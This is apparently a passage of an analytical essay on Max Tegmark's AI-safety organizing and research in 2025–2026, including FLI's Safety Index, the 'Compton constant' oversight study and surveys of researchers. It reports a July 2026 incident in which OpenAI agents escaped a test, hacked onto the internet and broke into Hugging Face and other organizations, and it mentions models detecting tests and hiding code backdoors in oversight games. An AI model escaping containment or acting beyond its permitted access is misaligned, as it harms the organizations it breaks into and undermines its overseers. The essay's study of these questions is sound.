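Tegmark's part in the progress was small. The improvement came mainly from companies training better general models and from groups building provers, many of them intended for mathematics. His group publicly predicted early on that this would work for software, and built tests that measured it when few existed. Other researchers have taken up some of this work. *AlgoVeri*, a paper from Princeton, Illinois and ETH Zürich, uses the word "vericoding" for its subject, and *AutoSpec* (2026) has a section titled "Vericoding Benchmarks" that covers both DafnyBench and its successor. But most reported scores for the strongest provers of late 2026 are on VERINA, AlgoVeri and PutnamBench, which other groups built.

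## 2025 to 2026: a public campaign against superintelligence

Tegmark's organizing moved from AI researchers to the general public while his research group was building tests for verified software. In April 2025 he was helping scientists agree on a list of research problems. By September 2026 he was briefing US senators, and FLI was campaigning with trade unions and religious groups.

### The Singapore consensus

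At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, which disappointed people who wanted international rules. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

On April 26 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tegmark sat on the eight-member planning committee with Bengio and Russell, and was one of five people who coordinated the writing of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how the committee drafted a list of research problems from existing agendas, sent it to everyone attending, and revised it several times. FLI had written the Asilomar principles in much the same way.

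The list has three parts:

- risk assessment, or measuring how likely and how serious a harm is;
- development, which means specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does it;
- control, or monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when necessary.

Russell and Tegmark's 2015 paper on research priorities covered much of the same ground. The group left out policy, which probably made it easier for American companies and Chinese institutes to agree. It also looked for safety research that competitors would benefit from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

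Two years after the pause letter, researchers at the leading labs were still willing to work with Tegmark on technical questions. But they took part as individuals, and much of the meeting's authority came from Singapore's government and from Bengio, whose international report on AI safety was the starting point. Some participants were already close to Tegmark, including his students Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni and two of FLI's first fellows, Stephen Casper and Erik Jones.

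A second meeting followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists Tegmark, now under FLI instead of MIT, among 14 steering committee members. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wanted tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI.

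They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. If so, a better list of research problems would not have helped much, which is a reasonable argument for pressuring the companies.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI had started to apply such pressure in November 2024 by giving AI companies school grades. The fourth edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. FLI's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew best. FLI averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall grade.

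| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

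Existential safety covers a company's plans for AI that matches or exceeds people. The reviewers judged even the better efforts "entirely inadequate".

Every company that answered the survey finished above every company that didn't. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the ranking may also partly reward openness. FLI acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Two indicators also measure cooperation with FLI: whether a company completed the survey, and whether it endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence. With equal weights, they would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score (two of ten indicators in one of six areas). But reviewers choose their own weights, and an independent scorecard would be better without these two indicators.

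The panel included Russell, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Sharon Li of Wisconsin, a programme chair of ICML 2026. Axios (2026) noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several of the reviewers share FLI's serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the Index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to download, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is fair for ordinary business use, but a customer who wants to do harm can also remove the controls.

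Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half the companies had taken part. But more than half had also taken part in the previous edition in December 2025, when five companies answered and, as Fortune (2025) reported, FLI graded eight. The Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The grades may have influenced smaller decisions, but they didn't prevent these changes.

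### The "Compton constant"

In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students published a mathematical study of how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones, and he put the chance of losing control in a race to build superintelligence at about 90 per cent. He called this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb test would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere.

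Tegmark wanted AI companies to calculate the figure for their own systems. The argument was that only a number would create the political will for safety standards, according to *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control*, a summary by Improve the News, the news site he founded.

To calculate such a number, somebody has to assume how much more capable the AI is than whatever oversees it, and that results from today's models will hold for far stronger ones. They also have to assume how many times oversight must succeed, whether its failures are independent, and whether people could recover from one. Small changes in these assumptions matter a lot. Suppose that each new generation of AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, independently of the others. Over 22 generations, the chance of at least one escape is

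1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

With a 1 per cent chance per generation, it is only about 20 per cent. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the study.)

Tegmark's 90 per cent figure is a judgement, even if some of the reasoning behind it is mathematical. Physicists on the bomb project could work from known physics and measured reaction rates, but nobody has comparable measurements for superintelligence.

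### The statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and control it, and there was "strong public buy-in". FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

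In 2023 FLI had asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than a particular one. Its new proposal set no time limit or technical threshold, and would not have required any company to withdraw an existing product. This avoided the earlier argument over whether six months was too long or too short. It also left hard questions unanswered, such as who would decide that scientists agreed, and at what point a company improving its chatbots would be developing superintelligence.

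Supporters quoted in FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), described the proposal in different ways. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it".

Tegmark also said there that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". In a poll commissioned by FLI, 5 per cent supported the current, unregulated development of AI, and he apparently counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. That exaggerated the opposition, which was already strong. When the same poll asked more directly about superintelligence, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

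AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000, compared with 33,000 for the pause letter. The signers included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Five Nobel laureates signed, including Frank Wilczek, who had written the 2014 newspaper article with Tegmark, Hawking and Russell.

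Several of the most eminent computer scientists also signed, including Bengio and Russell, who had supported the pause, Hinton, who had not signed that letter, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in China. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, though the chief executives of the first three had not done so at the launch.

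Six months earlier, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had set out a view of AI that offers little support for such a ban. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and they would rather make society better at coping with accidents and misuse. Their proposals overlap with the fourth area that the Singapore group added in 2026, so the two camps disagree more about how AI will develop than about what to do now.

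Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, debated the ban with Tegmark in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. They discussed whether governments should prohibit the technology, regulate it in other ways, or rely on liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, and the risks if one country imposed a ban alone. Liability works well when a court can assess the harm afterwards and the company can afford to pay for it, but it does little about a disaster that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts.

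The condition about scientific consensus is also a problem, because it is hard to see how scientists could agree that a machine is safe before anyone has built it. Tegmark's answer would be a proof of safety, but the dispute over provably safe AI showed that nobody knows how to write the specification such a proof would need.

### Unions, churches and advertising

In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar national campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. FLI's non-grant costs had nearly doubled the year before, from about $10 million to $19.5 million.

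On March 4 FLI presented *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) with a coalition that Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, called conservative, progressive and civic. The organizations listed on the declaration's website include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The list also includes AI safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI, but not the scientific societies that machine learning researchers belong to.

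The campaign group Ekō collected public signatures through its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, hoping to build the largest public campaign on AI in history. It appealed to people worried about surveillance, addictive products, disinformation and energy bills, and promised AI tools that people can trust and control. In the same month, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

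FLI continued with a Pro-Human Assembly later in the year. The approach makes political sense, because legislators listen to unions and churches, and far more voters care about their jobs and children than about superintelligence. It also partly answers the critics who in 2023 accused FLI of ignoring present harms. But a teachers' union can endorse the declaration without accepting Tegmark's 90 per cent figure, and its endorsement is not evidence of what machine learning researchers think.

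### The Senate briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, invited his colleagues to a private briefing on September 16, 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. In his letter to senators, Sanders also mentioned Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor his earlier employer, OpenAI, took the dangers seriously.

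The senators were to hear from the three for an hour. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and repeated his call for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

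### An "FDA for AI"

Tegmark wants binding standards for AI and the equivalent of clinical trials, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that companies must show a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. He made the case at length in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview from the summer of 2026. He said a health inspector who finds rats in a sandwich shop can close it, but could do nothing if the owner decided to release a superintelligent robot instead. He expected companies to put far more effort into safety if they couldn't sell anything without it. His example was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects before governments tightened their rules.

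The sandwich comparison is exaggerated, because California already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws. But none of these laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, which was the rule Tegmark meant.

The July incident poses a harder problem because it happened inside OpenAI, during a test of an unreleased system. A regulator that examined only finished products would have come too late. The FDA's rules offer a partial answer, since companies generally need its permission before they test an experimental drug on people. An AI regulator could likewise control risky tests and internal use. In the same interview, Tegmark called for a "red line" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds still better AI. But enforcing such limits would mean inspecting research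 as it happens, which is much more intrusive than checking products.

Drug trials also work because a drug has a stated purpose and a fixed composition. Doctors can give it to 3,000 patients with one disease and compare them with 3,000 who didn't get it. A general-purpose AI has no fixed list of uses, its makers change it often, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Regulators could still test for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but passing those tests wouldn't show that a system was safe in general.

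When reporters asked President Trump about the July incident, he gave the usual political objection that restrictions would put the United States second to China. Tegmark replied that whoever first builds something they can't control will lose along with everyone else. He also thought that China's government would never let a company create a rival to its power. Two countries can make agreements without trusting each other, he argued, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. His argument about China's interests is sensible, but a treaty on AI would be harder to check than one on missiles because most of the relevant work is software.

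Approval rules can also protect the companies that can best afford to comply. Mistral warned about a few firms deciding in private what is safe for everyone, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later called a similar plan from Anthropic's chief executive "regulatory capture". FLI could reduce this risk by exempting small models, although the size limit would need constant revision as small models improve.

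### What researchers made of it in 2026

By the autumn the public argument about AI no longer had two clear sides, as McQue (2026) explained in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for NPR. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI and a longtime sceptic of predictions of catastrophe, debated Tegmark in a video for the *New York Post*. In October he wrote about the debate under a headline that called Tegmark an "AI doomer".

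They disagreed over whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error. But according to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, both thought that companies can't regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs. Limiting access in this way is standard practice in computer security and is the first of ten principles for AI agents in a companion to the 2026 Singapore report.

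Tegmark said an agent spent four and a half days on its task, found that the best way to finish it was to hack its way onto the internet, and then broke into four other organizations. Nobody told it to do that, so human error can't be the full explanation. But people built the test and failed to contain the agent, so Etzioni's concern is also reasonable. Limiting access would help under either explanation.

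Jerry Kaplan, who has worked in AI for decades, told Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that the incidents had not vindicated the "doomers". James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, was more worried. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that the breaches had made regulation necessary, though he didn't want it to be more restrictive than it had to be. His group had published a paper on containing AI models the year before, and some people had told him he was guarding against science fiction. Mickens didn't mention Tegmark, and his reasons came from his own field.

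This makes it hard to give Tegmark much credit for the change of mood. PBS likewise linked the new calls for regulation to reports of OpenAI's agents going rogue. In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. Tegmark read nearly all their comments and found that many expected to lose control of AI within about two years. They knew the systems firsthand and hardly needed FLI to tell them about the danger.

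The July incident wasn't the only cause either. Before FLI released its Index that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to slow down or pause, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Index's staff complained that all these offers required rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Krueger welcomed the gestures but thought the companies were still hiding how urgent the risk was.

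In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

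Amodei's plan has much in common with an FDA for AI and covers training as well as release. The two men differ most over self-improvement, which Amodei would delay and Tegmark would forbid. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for limits at the United Nations in September but wanted practical measures. A few days later, in another *Statement*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint appeal by heads of state by urging governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

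Like FLI, the Center for AI Safety was campaigning. It was collecting signatures for a global slowdown through Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, with help from video creators who have more than 300 million subscribers combined. On November 18 it also organized a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Tegmark signed it, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and it had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

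FLI's Index had ranked Anthropic first that summer but given it a D+ for existential safety, so Tegmark wasn't contradicting the Index. The signers had less in common with one another, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Some accelerationists may have objected more to Anthropic's warnings than to its racing.

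## Papers, citations and former students by December 2026

Tegmark's research group had its most productive year in 2025, while FLI was taking its case to the public. By July 2026, ML Anthology's page *Tegmark, Max* listed 37 entries, nearly half of them from 2025.

| Period | Main conferences | TMLR | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021–2022 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023–2024 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
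| 2025 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 13 |

Reviewers for the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, not how important the result is. Workshops are small meetings held alongside the main conferences, and they accept work more easily. Four papers appear twice, first at a workshop and then at a conference or in TMLR, so the list covers 33 separate works. It leaves out "The Geometry of Truth", which appeared in 2024 at COLM, a newer conference on language models.

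This is a solid record for a physicist who had no standing in the field in 2014. His fame probably doesn't explain it, since conference reviewers don't see authors' names, although some will have recognized one of his papers from its preprint.

Tegmark is not the first author of any of the 37 entries. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the head of the group is often listed last. Tegmark is last on 13 of the 20 main-conference papers. Another researcher, such as Neel Nanda or MIT's Tommi Jaakkola, is last on the other seven. Ziming Liu is first author of seven entries, more than anyone else, and Joshua Engels co-wrote six of the nine conference papers from 2025. The output therefore depends heavily on a few students, some of whom have since left.

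Tegmark's newest paper, *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language* (2026), is about mathematics, not machine learning, and he is its only author. In it, he arranges 65 mathematical theories in a family tree and defines 88 structures that they describe. He uses a programming language with nine one-character commands. The program "jibjbfid", for example, subtracts one number from another by taking 1 from both until the second reaches zero, then returning what is left of the first.

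The subject is closer to his old idea that the universe is a mathematical structure than to his students' work. But he wants mathematicians to have to trust as little software as possible, a motive that carries over from his work on safety. He mentions a recently discovered bug in Lean that made it possible to prove false statements.

### Citations

Most of Tegmark's citations still come from cosmology. TopSciNet's *Tegmark, Max* gives him 57,001 citations in 2026 and ranks him 7th of 58,202 researchers in astronomy and astrophysics. Exaly's *Max Erik Tegmark* (2024) has counts for individual papers as of February 2024:

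| Paper | Subject | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh data release of the Sloan survey, 2009 | Cosmology | 4,201 |
| Detection of the sound-wave spacing in Sloan galaxies, 2005 | Cosmology | 3,564 |
| How Sloan galaxies cluster on different scales, 2004 | Cosmology | 1,426 |
| Finding conservation laws from trajectories, 2021 | Machine learning for physics | 56 |
| Finding hidden symmetries, 2022 | Machine learning for physics | 28 |
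| Finding physical laws in distorted video, 2021 | Machine learning for physics | 18 |

The comparison favors the cosmology papers, because they had at least 12 more years to collect citations and many astronomers use the Sloan data. The bottom three also appeared in physics journals, which machine learning researchers rarely read. But their citation counts still show how little attention some of his early work with neural networks received.

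The counts also predate the paper on KANs, which Liu's group posted in April 2024. By March 2026 it was the third most influential of the roughly 3,700 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, according to Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026), which ranks papers by citations in research papers and patents. The KAN paper had been public for a year before the conference, which gave it extra time to collect citations. The literature it started is still growing. Amir Noorizadegan and three co-authors released five versions of *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* between October 2025 and May 2026.

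"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" has drawn a much larger response than any of Tegmark's other machine learning papers, so most citations of his work in the field will reflect interest in KANs, much of which has little to do with AI safety.

A citation total also includes both users and critics. An engineer who models a floating structure with a KAN adds one citation, and so does a researcher who shows that an ordinary network does better. Researchers cite the AI Feynman paper largely for its test equations, and DafnyBench as a benchmark. They often cite the grokking papers to propose a different explanation, and "Language Models Represent Space and Time" to argue about what its maps mean. "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" is unusual because it is itself a criticism, so people who cite it against sparse autoencoders are agreeing with it.

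### Judgements by other researchers

Conference organizers choose a small share of accepted papers for a talk, called an oral, and a somewhat larger share as spotlights. Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group* lists two of the papers Liu wrote with Tegmark as orals: the KAN paper and their first paper on grokking. *Omnigrok* was a spotlight. Specialist reviewers judged all three favourably, but before anybody had had much time to test them. Later tests showed that KANs perform worse than ordinary networks on most tasks and that the size of a network's weights doesn't fully explain grokking.

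Specialists in interpretability seem to regard the group as a respected contributor rather than a founder of the field. Barez and colleagues trace the subject from the 1980s to mid-2024 in the introduction to their review. They credit many contributions, including Nanda's work on modular addition, Chris Olah's programme on circuits and the first sparse autoencoders for large models, but none of the papers from Tegmark's group. But a short history leaves out a lot, and most of the group's conference papers on language models came late in that period or after it.

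Few researchers have publicly judged Tegmark's technical work as a whole. Hatfield-Dodds made the bluntest remark about any of it, calling guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", but that work had many other authors. Most researchers have responded by running their own experiments on a particular claim. This is normal in science and suggests that they treat his group's papers like anyone else's.

### Students and co-authors

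An older membership list of the Tegmark AI Safety Group names four doctoral students (Liu, Engels, Eric Michaud and David Baek) and one master's student, Subhash Kantamneni. Wes Gurnee and Samuel Marks, Tegmark's collaborators on the papers about maps and truth, are not on the list. Marks was at another university.

| Person | Link to Tegmark | Later position or work |
|---|---|---|
| Ziming Liu | Doctoral student, 2021–2025 | Assistant professor at Tsinghua University |
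| Joshua Engels | Doctoral student | Co-wrote Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability plan, December 2025 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student, thesis in May 2025 | Co-wrote the 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders |
| David Baek | Doctoral student | Still in the group in May 2026 |
| Wes Gurnee | Co-author | Anthropic's interpretability team |

Liu, the student behind the group's most cited paper, has continued the physics side of the work. Tsinghua University's page *Ziming LIU* lists his interests as building AI models inspired by science, understanding AI with scientific methods, and using AI to make discoveries. It includes interpretability as a future interest but does not mention safety.

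Kantamneni's work was much closer to Tegmark's worries about losing control of AI. Kantamneni's *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (2025) combined the papers on arithmetic and sparse autoencoders with the oversight study behind Tegmark's "Compton constant". In that study, AI systems played four games, including a debate and one where a player hides a back door in code.

Engels, Kantamneni and Gurnee have since worked on interpretability with researchers at leading AI companies. This is good evidence that the companies value what the three learned at MIT. Their success is awkward for Tegmark, though, because FLI objects to such jobs.

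The clearest statement that Tegmark changed somebody's direction comes from Max Tan, who had studied physics and AI as an undergraduate. Tan writes in his thesis that Tegmark "introduced me to the field of formal verification", and that their weekly meetings helped him keep sight of what was at stake in the real world. Thesis acknowledgments are always polite, but Tan describes a specific effect. He also credits fellow lab members Baek, Ionel Chiosa and Leo Yao with much of the engineering advice and technical feedback.

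Former students' careers are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look, because the group advertised for people who were already "concerned about humanity losing control" of AI. Some of its students would probably have gone into safety research under a different supervisor.

### Surveys of machine learning researchers

A few dozen students and co-authors can't show what the rest of the field thinks. The longest record comes from AI Impacts, the project that received one of FLI's first grants. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report its surveys of 2022 and 2023, compare them with the one from 2016, and summarize several by other groups. The last row of the table comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

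| Year | Who answered | Response rate | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from NeurIPS and ICML | 22% | Should society prioritize AI safety research more? | 49% said more |
| 2019 | 524 authors from the same conferences | 20% | How likely is an extremely bad long-run outcome? | Median 2% |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same conferences | 17% | Should society prioritize AI safety research more? | 68% said more |
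| 2022 | 327 computational linguists | 5% | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | Should society prioritize AI safety research more? | 70% said more |
| Published 2026 | Over 4,000 AI researchers | 4% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

The full question in the first, third and fifth rows began "How much should society prioritize AI safety research" and asked for a comparison with the current level. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than at making it more capable. That covers far more than superintelligence, so somebody who wanted more work on biased hiring software could also answer "more".

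The dates make it hard to credit the pause letter with the change. Support rose 19 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the letter. It rose only 2 more points by October 2023, seven months after the letter. Only 263 people answered this question in 2022, so chance could easily produce a 2-point difference.

On another question, researchers became slightly more optimistic over the same 14 months. They had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 per cent among five outcomes. The average probability for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, fell from 14 to 9 per cent, while the median stayed at 5 per cent.

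The 2023 survey also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity:

- much slower: 5 per cent;
- somewhat slower: 30 per cent;
- the current speed: 27 per cent;
- somewhat faster: 23 per cent;
- much faster: 16 per cent.

This is the best available evidence of how the field felt about slowing down that year, though the question wasn't specifically about a six-month pause in training the largest models. Slightly more people wanted to speed up than to slow down.

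The median researcher surveyed put the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 answers, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Russell argues that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half of those asked considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

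Survey respondents in 2023 had little confidence in intelligible AI, Tegmark's other goal. Of these, 61 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

### Why 5 per cent and 3 per cent can both be right

O'Donovan's group asked respondents for their single greatest worry, which may explain why its survey seems to contradict the one by AI Impacts. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, the coder who read most of the answers, gives a full breakdown of 3,718 of them. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, and existential risk had 3.4 per cent.

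The low figure depends partly on how she sorted the answers. She had separate categories for alignment and control, which got 4 per cent, and for advanced AI, human disempowerment and general safety. Together with existential risk, these come to at most about 12 per cent, still a small minority but roughly as many people as named malicious use.

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, criticized the rival survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She noted its 4 per cent response rate and said that its organizers had apparently left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She has an obvious interest in the comparison, but AI Impacts did take more precautions. It paid people to take part and didn't mention risk in the invitation. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI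 can't have produced that figure by themselves.

Her survey has critics too. Tom Dietterich, one of FLI's first grantees, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that it focused on how much people should worry instead of on careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction" without an explanation of how it would happen. This is a fair objection to the 5 per cent figure, since two people who give the same number may be imagining different events.

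### Why the surveys can't measure Tegmark's influence

Measuring the effect of the pause letter would have required surveying the same researchers shortly before and after it, and comparing them with others who hadn't heard of it. The AI Impacts surveys were more than a year apart. Grace and colleagues list what happened in between, including ChatGPT, two open letters on safety (one of them FLI's) and new interest from governments, and we can't separate the effects of these events using the survey answers.

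People can be surveyed before and after a single event, as the audience of a public discussion was in the Harvard study. But before the discussion, that audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 40 to 60 per cent, around ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are already unusual, and the same is probably true of many who go to FLI's conferences.

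People around Tegmark also helped to produce the surveys. FLI gave AI Impacts an early grant, and Grace and colleagues thank Tegmark and Tallinn among dozens of people who helped with their research. The surveys are therefore partly a result of FLI's work as well as a test of it, though this doesn't make the answers wrong.

There is also little recent evidence of what researchers think. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but hadn't published the results by October 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is newer, but its 272 participants are experts on AI risk, not a sample of machine learning researchers. Even they disagreed about priorities. When each chose three of 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent. All of these answers predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test.
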